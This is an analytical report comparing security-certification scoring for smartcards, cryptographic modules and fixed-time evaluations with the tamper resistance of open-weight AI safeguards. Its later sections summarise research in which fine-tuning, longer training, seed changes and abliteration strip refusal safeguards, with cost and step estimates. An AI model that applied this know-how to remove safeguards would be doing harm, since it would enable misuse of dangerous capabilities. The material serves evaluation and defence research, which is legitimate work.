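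However, adding the two scores hides which of them is high. Identifying an attack on another card might take more than a month (5 points), experts in several fields (7), sensitive information (4) and specialised equipment (3), for a score of 19. The resulting script could then let anyone with an ordinary computer break further cards in under an hour, so exploitation would score only 2. With a total of 21, this card would also be Enhanced-Basic. A bank should worry much more about this card once the script is public, but it would need to see both scores to know that.

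One rule partly addresses the problem. If the attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, exploitation generally gets no points, because the script can include the key (much as someone who strips an AI model of its safeguards can share the stripped copy). A card can hardly earn a High rating from identification alone. Without open samples or packaging, the other five factors add up to at most 32 points, and the card needs 31.

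The assumption that attackers share their scripts is deliberately pessimistic. ENISA notes that rival criminal groups may well keep a profitable attack to themselves. Evaluators also stop awarding points for inventing an attack technique once the certification body decides the technique is no longer new, so the same attack can score less in a later evaluation.

### Open samples and sibling products

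Laboratories sometimes test special versions of a product. On an "open sample", evaluators can run their own software and switch off some of the defences. On a "sample with known secrets", they choose or know the secret key, so they can check whether an attack has found it. These samples save a lot of time. A normal card might disable itself when it detects a laser, while an open sample lets evaluators scan the whole chip for weak spots before attacking the real card.

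The samples also give evaluators an advantage that real attackers may not have, so evaluators calculate the score twice, once by estimating what the attack would take without the special sample, and once by counting the effort they actually spent and adding points for how hard the sample would be to obtain. The lower total normally counts. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and requires further analysis if they are not.

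On a more resistant card, an expert without an open sample would need more than a month and between 30 and 100 cards for the same laser attack, so identification would score 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 17. With an open sample, the laboratory finishes in under a week with only a few cards, but the manufacturer treats the sample as sensitive, which adds five points. Identification therefore scores 2 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 5 = 17 as well. Exploitation adds 9 in both cases, so the total is 26 and the card is rated Moderate.

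If the manufacturer also sells a cheaper chip that shares the relevant features but has fewer defences, an attacker could practise on that chip instead of stealing an open sample. ENISA calls such a chip a "sibling product". The developer has to analyse whether any exist, and if one does, the evaluators adjust the points for the open sample. If anybody can buy the sibling but it isn't publicly known that it can replace the open sample, the sample counts as restricted, which is worth two points instead of five. The second total then falls to 23 and the card drops to Enhanced-Basic, even though the card itself hasn't changed.

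The evaluators make an exception when the attack would be impractical without the sample. If the sample isn't public and the developer formally asserts that users can't access the function it provides, they discard the calculation with the sample and rate the attack "not practical". This keeps a card from failing just because the laboratory had privileges that no outsider could get. It also makes the result depend on a statement by the company that wants the certificate, although the evaluators have to reassess the card if the company changes that statement.

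### Estimating effort that nobody spent

A score measures the effort an attack would take, including any steps the laboratory did not carry out. Evaluators often stop once they have shown that an attack works and estimate the remaining effort. Exploitation scores in particular are often estimates, because repeating the whole attack on another card would add little information.

Suppose evaluators recover two of a key's sixteen bytes in three weeks. If their measurements show that each remaining pair would take as long, the whole attack would take 24 weeks, and elapsed time would score six points for identification instead of three. The evaluators need a good reason to think that effort grows in proportion to the number of bytes, and might find that an attacker could brute-force the last few. For estimates above four months, ENISA requires analysis or measurements and does not accept intuition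 or a lucky success.

Evaluators estimate mainly because of cost. ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch to take about three person-months after the initial analysis of possible weaknesses. Testing an application on an already certified chip takes one to three person-months. ENISA says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product in practice, and that it would be unreasonable to expect laboratories to spend longer. The evaluators explain their estimates in the report, and the developer can challenge them. If the developer disputes an extrapolation, the laboratory runs tests beyond those it planned. If the parties still disagree, the certification body decides.

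In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) criticised the gap between laboratories, which have limited resources and skill that varies with the technology, and real attackers, whom he described as experts with unlimited resources. No single attacker has unlimited resources, but many attackers working for years can easily spend more than three months in total. He thought laboratories should do better than attackers where access to the product is restricted, because they get documents and samples that outsiders can't. He thought laboratories would find it difficult to compete where everyone has free access, as is clearly the case with open-weight models.

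ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), the equivalent document for products such as payment terminals, counts a day as 8 hours, a week as 40 and a month as 180. When a machine works unattended, evaluators divide the time by three, because a computer can run 24 hours a day while a person works eight. A computation that runs unattended for 72 hours therefore counts as 24 hours, or three working days. Evaluators may not score each step separately and add up the results, since that would count the same expert and tools several times.

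This document also uses different point values. An expert is worth two points for identification and three for exploitation, compared with five and four for smartcards. Smartcard and payment terminal scores are therefore not comparable, even though both come from the same certification scheme.

### Evaluation in a fixed time

Common Criteria evaluations don't have a set length, unlike evaluations under fixed-time schemes. The European standard for fixed-time evaluation is EN 17640, CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (October 2022). EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026) lists an amended 2026 edition as valid in Estonia from 15 July. According to CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 helps evaluate the cybersecurity of ICT products* (2022), the standard is compatible with national schemes in France, Spain, Germany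 and the Netherlands.

In the French and German schemes, the laboratory and the certification body agree on a budget of 15 to 60 person-days before the evaluation starts. ANSSI and BSI say the budget depends on the product's complexity and is consistent with the expected attacker's strength. The manufacturer supplies a security target of only about ten pages and can't change the product during the evaluation. The evaluators concentrate on the most critical, exposed or error-prone features, and revise their test plan as they learn more.

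Sixty person-days is about three months for one person and roughly what ENISA expects for testing a new smartcard chip, so the biggest fixed-time budgets aren't necessarily small. But these budgets cover the whole evaluation, including reading the documentation and checking that the product does what the manufacturer claims.

A fixed budget makes the cost predictable. Readers can learn from it how hard the laboratory tried, as they can from the minutes on a UL label, but not how much effort a successful attack would take. EN 17640 includes a method for calculating attack potential, and whoever sets up a scheme has to decide which attackers each assurance level assumes. But CEN-CENELEC warns in a note that fixed-time evaluations are unlikely to be able to address attackers with Moderate or High potential. Evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match such attackers, and these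 schemes try to require as little of it as possible. The standard can still support certificates at the "high" assurance level of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, because that law uses the word differently.

Similar schemes exist for the chips in connected devices. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips and software, published *PSA Certified Attack Methods* in 2025. It describes attacks for laboratories to consider in a fixed-time evaluation of a chip's "root of trust", the component that provides its basic security functions. The scheme focuses on software attacks that criminals could carry out on many devices at once. It keeps elapsed time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment as factors, but has its own rating table.

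### Does the smartcard method work for software?

Few other scoring methods have gained acceptance, so laboratories use the smartcard method for products it was never meant for. O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, argues in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026) that the method fits software badly. His main example is the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a phone's processor that handles sensitive tasks.

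Smartcards often share secret keys, so extracting the key from one card can compromise a whole class of them. Phones usually have individual keys, so breaking one is not a catastrophe unless the attack is easy to repeat on others. Smartcard evaluators worry mostly about physical attacks because the software on a card is simple. Remote attacks matter more for phones because they are online. Manufacturers also update phones regularly, which is difficult or impossible with many smartcards.

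Several of the factors therefore matter little for remote software attacks. The number of samples matters mainly when attacks destroy the product, which remote attacks don't do, and a remote attacker doesn't have to remove the chip's packaging. The table also omits conditions that can decide whether a software attack works, such as whether the attacker already has certain privileges or whether the victim has to open a file. O'Donoghue lists these conditions but questions whether they should be part of the rating.

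His worked example is an attack on the trusted execution environment in phones with Qualcomm chips. The attacker already controls one of the four Android processes that may communicate with it, and exploits four weaknesses in turn:

1. The attacker gets an application inside the trusted environment to write partly controlled data to an address of the attacker's choice.
2. They use this to redirect one of the application's commands.
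3. They run their own code inside the application.
4. They overwrite a pointer in the environment's core software and take control of it.

Remote attacks on trusted execution environments are rare in practice, according to O'Donoghue, and almost every known example combines several weaknesses. Each weakness gets only six to eight points for identification when scored individually. Most weaknesses can't be exploited on their own, and many just crash the device.

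The smartcard method requires scoring the attack as a whole, but that doesn't help much. If one expert with standard equipment needs more than a month for all four steps, identification scores 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, just three points more than the hardest step alone. If the finished program then runs on an ordinary computer in under an hour and needs no skill, exploitation adds two. The total of 13 is too low for any rating. That score may be fair as a warning about what happens after somebody publishes the program, but it understates how hard it is to find four weaknesses that work together.

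There have been other attempts to adapt the factors. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), written for software that people use to log in securely, takes some factors from the general method and adds others suited to software. O'Donoghue instead proposes three levels based on how the attacker works:

| Resistance to | Attacker's expertise and time | Methods |
|---|---|---|
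| Low attacks | Little expertise on the target, limited time | Basic code analysis, random test inputs, public tools |
| Medium attacks | Significant expertise, limited time | Advanced analysis, test inputs designed around the software, home-made or adapted tools |
| Advanced attacks | High expertise, significant time | Deeper analysis and more development of tools |

The levels also differ in what the attacker finds, from obvious programming errors to weaknesses that require a deep understanding of the software. These levels are easier to picture than a sum of points, and they put more weight on understanding the target. But the proposal doesn't define "limited" or "significant" time, so two laboratories could easily disagree about a product. O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic under elapsed time but doesn't suggest how to score them. If an agent can find in a day what used to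 take an expert a month, evaluators will have to decide whether to count the agent's time or the expert's.

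## What do the FIPS 140 physical-security levels promise?

The FIPS 140 levels mostly describe the product itself, whereas burglary ratings and Common Criteria scores describe an attack on it. A buyer of a Level 3 device learns that it has a strong casing and erases its keys when somebody tampers with the cover, but not how many hours the casing would resist an attack.

### Modules and their keys

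A cryptographic module is a set of hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, signs documents or performs similar functions. The vendor has to define its boundary exactly. A module can be a single chip, a card in a server or a free-standing box. Banks, for example, use them to check PINs.

The algorithms are usually public, so security depends on keeping the keys secret. A thief who copies a bank's signing key can forge its signature from anywhere, and the bank may not notice because it still has its own copy. Passwords and firewalls are little help once the thief has the module on a workbench and can drill into it, probe its wiring or disturb its power supply until it makes mistakes.

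The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published FIPS 140 in 1994. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It is only a few pages long and takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Vendors hire accredited laboratories to test their modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. If a laboratory finds a shortcoming, the vendor corrects it and resubmits the module, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025). The May 2025 manual still refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, although a third edition, ISO/IEC (2025), came out that February.

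NIST intends the four levels to suit different kinds of data, from routine administrative records to information that protects lives, and different locations, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected one. A Level 1 module may therefore be a sensible choice in a guarded room.

### The four levels

| Level | Enclosure | Tamper evidence | Erasing keys | Abnormal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
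| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | None | An operator may follow a procedure | None |
| 2 | Opaque covering or casing | Seals, coating or casing that show signs of tampering | The module erases them on command | None |
| 3 | Strong casing or hard coating that resists probing | Individually identifiable seals | Also immediately, if somebody tampers with a removable cover or door | Sensors or laboratory tests for temperature and voltage |
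| 4 | As Level 3, with sensors covering the whole enclosure | As Level 3 | Also immediately, if somebody tampers with any part of the enclosure | Sensors for temperature and voltage, and protection against induced faults |

The requirements for casings and sensors given here come from summaries in a guide by the chip maker AMD, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), and a table by the testing laboratory atsec (2019). The rules on erasure come mainly from Schaffer's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (2020), which lists them for laboratories.

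At Level 2, an attacker may still get in but shouldn't be able to without leaving marks. The marks help only if the owner inspects the module. Seals at Level 3 must be individually identifiable, for instance by number, because otherwise an attacker could replace a broken seal with an identical new one.

Levels 3 and 4 differ much as a TL-30 safe differs from a TL-30X6. Level 3 requires sensors only on removable covers and doors, so the module needn't react when somebody drills through a wall. A Level 4 module must detect tampering on every side. A vendor might wrap the circuits in a mesh of fine wires, so that a drill from any direction breaks one and triggers the erasure.

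Erasure has to finish before an attacker could obtain the keys. To check that it works, the tester sends the erase command and then tries to use every unprotected key the module held. Properly encrypted keys may stay in the module, since they are useless without the key that decrypts them.

Heat, cold and unusual voltages can weaken these defences. A processor that gets too little power may skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a password, and very cold memory chips can retain data for a while after losing power. A module can guard against this with sensors that continuously measure temperature and voltage, and shut it down or erase its unprotected keys when a reading leaves the normal range. At Level 3, the vendor can instead have a laboratory show that the module keeps working normally, shuts down or erases its keys under such conditions. Level 4 requires the sensors, as well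 as protection against faults that an attacker induces with brief voltage changes, radiation, lasers or disturbances to the clock signal (ISO/IEC, 2012).

### How the overall level is calculated

Physical security is one of eleven areas in FIPS 140-3. The others include operator authentication, key management, self-tests and life-cycle assurance, which covers matters such as design documents and delivery. The module gets a level in each area, and the lowest becomes its overall level. Slides from the International Cryptographic Module Conference, ICMC (2015), describe the rule for the previous version, FIPS 140-2:

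overall level = min(level in area 1, …, level in area 11).

A module with Level 4 for physical security, Level 2 for authentication and Level 3 for everything else is therefore a Level 2 module.

Taking the minimum is reasonable when the areas are alternative ways in, because an attacker who can guess the password has no reason to drill. It makes less sense for design documents, which aren't a way in. The overall level can also understate physical security, since a module rated Level 2 overall may be anywhere from Level 2 to Level 4 in that area. A buyer who worries mainly about theft therefore has to look up the physical level separately. Software-only modules have no casing, so their overall level provides no information about physical protection.

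### Features instead of minutes or points

FIPS laboratories do attack the modules. NIST's manual suggests tools including craft knives, a rotary tool with drilling and grinding bits, dentists' picks, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun and spray coolant. But testers use these tools to check whether the module has the features its level requires. The module passes or fails each requirement, and nobody converts the attack into minutes or points.

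This gives designers clear targets. An engineer who wants Level 4 knows before building a prototype that sensors must cover the whole enclosure, whereas one who wants 31 points under Common Criteria can't be sure of the total until the evaluators have looked for easier attacks. Other standards can also refer to a level. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for AI companies that want to protect secret model weights from the most capable states. It requires at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between a company's facilities.

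Many of the tests are easy to repeat. Two laboratories that shine the same light at a casing should agree on whether they can see the circuits inside, and both can check whether a key still works after the erase command. Schaffer requires laboratories to describe their methods and results and, for operational tests, their tools as well.

Physical tests still depend partly on the tester. A NIST project to automate validation excludes them for now because of their nature. *Test Evidence Workstream* gives the example of removing a seal without leaving evidence, which one tester might manage and another might not. The rules also need regular interpretation. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) lists new guidance from September 2025 on reusing physical test evidence and from November 2026 on environmental testing.

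The main disadvantage is that nobody measures resistance. Level 3 calls for a "hard" coating or a "strong" casing, and a presenter at ICMC asked what these words meant in the previous version. ISO/IEC defines hardness as relative resistance to denting, scratching or bending, but sets no minimum. Under Schaffer's rules, the vendor describes how hard the material is and explains why that is appropriate for the module. The tester checks that the material matches the description, including at the lowest and highest temperatures the vendor expects during use, storage or shipping. Vendors therefore partly set their own targets. Two modules might both be Level 3 even if an attacker could grind through one casing in ten minutes and needed two days for the other.

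NIST writes that the primary goal in designing a security system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. A company with keys worth a million dollars would need an estimate of the attacker's costs to judge whether a module meets that goal, and the levels, which NIST calls qualitative, don't include one. NIST also warns that conforming to the standard is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure. A separate specification, ISO/IEC (2015), surveys physical attacks from simple ones to those that require trained people and considerable resources, but a buyer can't infer from a FIPS level which of these attacks a module would survive.

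Lists of required features can also lag behind attackers. In differential power analysis, the attacker calculates a module's key from variations in its power consumption, without opening the casing. FIPS 140-2, from 2001, treated this as an additional attack that may require mitigation, according to the archived Wikipedia article *FIPS 140*. NIST introduced requirements for such non-invasive attacks in 2019 and described them as the only major change in FIPS 140-3.

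A list of features would be an even weaker guide for AI models. Engineers have long experience of how well steel and resin resist drilling, but nobody can yet predict from a description of a model's training how long its safeguards will last.

### Which features have a counterpart in model weights?

A cryptographic module keeps its keys secret. The developer of an open-weight model publishes all the weights that an attacker might want to change, so the model has nothing like an opaque casing. Training that makes a model slow to fine-tune is a bit like a hard coating.

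Cryptographic hashes do give open-weight models a counterpart to tamper evidence. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. The developer publishes the hash of the weights, and users who got the model elsewhere compare it with the hash of their own copy. If somebody has changed even one weight, the hashes will differ. Comparing hashes is more reliable than checking a seal, which a skilled attacker may be able to lift and put back.

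However, the comparison helps only honest users who want the original model. Attackers who fine-tune their own copies already know that the weights have changed, and the mismatch doesn't stop them from running the modified model. People also modify models for harmless reasons, such as making them small enough for a laptop, so a different hash doesn't show that the safeguards are gone. The owner of a module with a broken seal can stop using its keys and issue new ones, but a developer who finds a stripped copy of a model online has nothing comparable to cancel.

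Tamper response is harder to reproduce in open weights because it needs a powered circuit that senses the attack. AMD, for instance, offers a component that monitors a chip's debugging port and can erase a key from battery-backed memory. A battery can keep the circuit working after a thief unplugs the device. Erasing the key achieves little, however, if the thief can get another usable copy. A file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it into a program, and the attacker chooses the program. The attacker can also make as many copies of the file as they like before starting.

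The nearest attempt at a tamper response is a model that self-destructs. Its developer trains it so that learning from harmful data damages its general abilities. Suppose an attacker takes one small fine-tuning step, with learning rate η, to reduce the model's error on harmful data, L_harm. The weights change from θ to

θ′ = θ − η∇L_harm(θ).

To a first approximation, the error on ordinary tasks, L_ord, then changes by

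L_ord(θ′) − L_ord(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_ord(θ) · ∇L_harm(θ).

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and each step that makes the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at ordinary ones, at least near the released weights. The developer looks for weights that have this property but work well until someone tampers with them. If the defence succeeds, the attacker ends up with a model that writes nonsense.

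But the attacker still has the original download. They can reload it and try a lower learning rate, or mix ordinary text into the harmful data so that the training repairs the damage as it occurs. They can also try abliteration, which involves no training and so doesn't directly trigger this mechanism. If the model collapses, they lose only the time and computation they spent on that run.

Suppose each tampering run costs $200 and has a one in 20 chance of success. On average, the attacker needs 20 runs and spends $4,000, or less if they learn from their failures. A thief with the same chance against a module that erases its keys would have a 95% chance of losing the keys for good on the first attempt. A self-destructing safeguard on an open-weight model can't stop the attacker from trying again after a failed run. It may make tampering more expensive, but only tests can show by how much.

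For that, the response would have to be in the hardware that runs the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI chips that work only with a valid licence. It points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas hardware is physical and others can be kept from using it. It also says that such chips will need robust protection against tampering, possibly by states. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt a company's secret weights only internally and protect them there from physical attack. In principle, a developer could distribute encrypted weights that only such chips can decrypt. Customers could then run the model but not copy or change the decrypted weights, so it would no longer be an open-weight model.

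## How much tampering do open-weight safeguards withstand today?

Open-weight safeguards don't withstand much tampering today. Most safeguards that developers add after a model's main training fail within a few hundred fine-tuning steps when outsiders attack them. Filtering the training data holds up much longer, but someone who already has suitable data can probably undo it for less than $200 of computing. The evidence comes from a few research groups, each using its own attacks and definition of failure.

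### TAR and its first outside test

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR, a method of training safeguards to resist tampering. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and simulates attacks by fine-tuning copies of the model on harmful data. During each attack, the developer checks whether the safeguard still works, then adjusts the original weights so that it would have worked better.

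*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the attacks that earlier studies ran. TAR's inventors tested it for up to 500 steps, with up to 128 examples per step. If both maximums applied to the same run, it processed 64,000 examples, which sounds much more impressive than 500 steps. Part of the gap between inventors' claims and outside tests may therefore be a difference in units, since Casper and colleagues give inventors' claims in examples and outside tests in steps.

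But TAR also had problems that a change of units would not fix. Qi and colleagues (2025) retested it along with another defence, RepNoise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts that repeating the attack with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance details such as the order of the examples, was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests. Changing the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data also overturned conclusions. Attackers can vary all of these, and trying a new seed takes no skill, so a defence shouldn't earn a durability rating if the result depends on the seed.

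### Four ways to plan for an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when the attacker changes nothing except to train for longer. They first surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Three of the fifteen try to make the model self-destruct, and the rest try to keep it from learning harmful behaviour.

All fifteen defences build on an ordinary training objective, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers other requests well. They extend it in four ways, which Zloczower and colleagues call templates.

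| Template | What the developer aims for | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The model still refuses after any small change to its weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | The model's activations on harmful text contain little that further training could use | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | The model has some desired property after a simulated attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
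| Coupling trap | Learning harmful answers damages the model's ordinary abilities | SEAM, SDD |

In the robust-basin template, the developer minimises

max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), taking the maximum over all δ in Δ.

Here θ stands for the released weights, Δ for the set of changes the developer prepares for, and L_c for the model's error on ordinary tasks. The number λ sets how much that error counts. The developer looks for weights that still work after the worst change in the set. In the look-ahead template, the objective is

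L_align(θ) + λR(θ′),

where θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack and R is a penalty. For TAR, the penalty is high if the safeguard has failed by then. For CTRAP, it is high if the model is still useful. CTRAP's developer simulates a single harmful step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

The formulas show where the protection may end. Δ contains only changes up to a certain size, and θ′ is only as far from θ as the simulated attack went. Information removal deals with the model's activations during the developer's training, and a coupling trap may work only near the released weights. Nobody renews these protections after release, but the attacker can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that resistance would wear off. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a defence could in principle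 cover a region so large that leaving it would take a lot of training.

### Six defences under a longer attack

To test the prediction, they applied six of the defences to each of four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning represented the robust basin, Booster and CTRAP the look-ahead template, and SDD the coupling trap. They tested no defence that relies mainly on information removal.

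The attacker trained each model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, going through them three times in batches of eight, for 3,375 steps. The researchers ran this attack at three learning rates on each of the 24 defended models, for a total of 72 runs, and did the same with the four undefended models. They saved the model at 21 points in each run. At each point, an automated judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The researchers measured capability as accuracy on 600 general questions.

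In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference by the end of training. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

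The count of 72 includes runs in which harmfulness barely moved, so the individual results are more informative. These four are from the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | From 0.013 to 0.393 | From 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | From 0.028 to 0.521 | From 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | From 0.455 to 0.255 |
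| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | From 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine even made the model more capable. CTRAP is meant to make an attacked model collapse, but the model lost only about an eighth of its capability. VAA on Qwen3 is a better result for the defender, because the attacked model was moderately harmful but did about as well as guessing on the general questions, most of which have four options.

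VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at every learning rate and checkpoint. However, the defended model scored only 0.425 for capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. Probably few developers would accept losing more than a third of the model's capability score for this protection. The same defence also did much worse on Qwen3, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

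The study has several limits. Each run used a single random seed, which matters given what Qi and colleagues found. The attacker saw the same 9,000 examples three times, so the experiment tests longer training but not more data. Outsiders rather than the inventors set up the defences, and they had to adapt SAM-unlearning from removing knowledge of biology to refusing requests. The researchers also used the 600 questions that measured capability to help choose the settings for four of the defences. VAA on Zephyr might still fail under an attack longer than 3,375 steps.

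Readers also can't use the curves to find the smallest attack that works. The learning rate started at zero and rose over the first 337 steps, which suits a long run. An attacker planning a short run would raise it sooner and might succeed in fewer steps than the curves suggest.

Even so, the experiment supports a rule that Zloczower and colleagues take from earlier work on attacking AI systems: testers should plot an attack's success against its length. Carlini and colleagues gave this advice in 2019 because few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Likewise, somebody who has set up a 500-step fine-tuning run can let it continue overnight.

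### Filtering the training data

All the defences above start from a model that has already learned from harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed such text before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about topics such as modifying viruses. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version of the pipeline they then used a small classifier to choose which of these to keep in the last phase of training. Filtering removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

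The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the 405 of its 1,273 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the filters removed roughly half of the measurable knowledge. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

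The attack consisted of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific papers from the relevant field. The filtered models learned from the papers but still performed worse than the unfiltered model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles also didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

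This attack was larger than any in the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues compare with their own. Those studies also tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge from language models, and each study's longest run was between 8 and 3,000 steps. Łucki and colleagues ran the 3,000 steps with one example per step, so they processed 3,000 examples. TAR's developers stopped at 500 steps but may have processed about twenty times as many examples.

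It is less clear what the result means for an attacker's budget, because two groups interpret the same experiment differently. On its *Deep Ignorance* web page, EleutherAI counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered one after the attack, and so treats the safeguard as having survived 10,000 steps. The group doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps.

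Estimates of that price differ too, though the computing is cheap in each case. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs, which puts a single run at about $50 at $5 per processor-hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170 at the same rate, close to the $200 estimate in the Effective Altruism Forum post.

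The data for an attack may be expensive. Creating the collection of papers and the test questions cost the Center for AI Safety and its partners more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dangerous material is probably harder to find than these papers, which researchers chose because they were relatively harmless. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker needs or how good it must be, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a serious obstacle. Estimates of $50 or $170 therefore apply to an attacker who already has the data and knows how to use it.

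Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models that another group had trained on data with toxic and generally harmful text removed. These models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Results vary even for knowledge. Casper and colleagues mention that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

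Adding circuit breaking largely kept the filtered models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and such prompts.

### Filtered protein models

Filtering training data suits specialised biology models because their developers know fairly well which data is dangerous. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and developers usually release the weights. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Some of the worrying information was present in the filtered models even without fine-tuning.

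Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a more systematic test. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at filling in missing parts of those proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The two largest models also became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The effect grew with model size.

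The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. They counted a model as recovered once it performed as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost between $47 and $79. Other abilities declined only slightly. The institute (AISI) announced the study on 26 October 2026 and described filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

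As model size increased 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the computation needed for recovery rose roughly 30- to 80-fold. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle in much larger models. But they trained each model only once, and nobody knows whether the trend continues or applies to chatbots.

The headline figure is the highest one, for the group of viral proteins on which performance recovered most slowly. In the model with 650 million parameters, performance on proteins from some human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first measurement, with less than a sixth of what the slowest group required. A rating based on the slowest group would therefore overstate the protection for the viruses that matter most. However, the tests measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, and there is no established way to convert that into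 a risk of harm. The figures also leave out the work of finding the data, which is reasonable here because most of it is public.

### A common test

Hossain and colleagues created TamperBench to address the problem that every group designs its own attack. Some of its nine attacks imitate ordinary customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data, others imitate malicious users, and one manipulates the model's activations without changing any weights. Each attack is tried 40 times, and its score is the highest harmfulness among the attempts in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

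Without the 10% limit, the search can select models that are barely useful. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, for example, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack worked well against each of the 21 models. Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all of them and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though much less so. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where Llama-3-70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after an attack with only 64 harmful examples.

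Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that the inventors of various defences had published. TAR did best, reducing the worst case by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Wrongly formatted answers caused part of the drop, and wrong answers caused the rest. Because the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, an attack on TAR could count as successful even if the attacked model scored just over 16%. The harmfulness figures alone don't show how poorly the attacked model performs on general tasks, or that most of that loss came from the defence.

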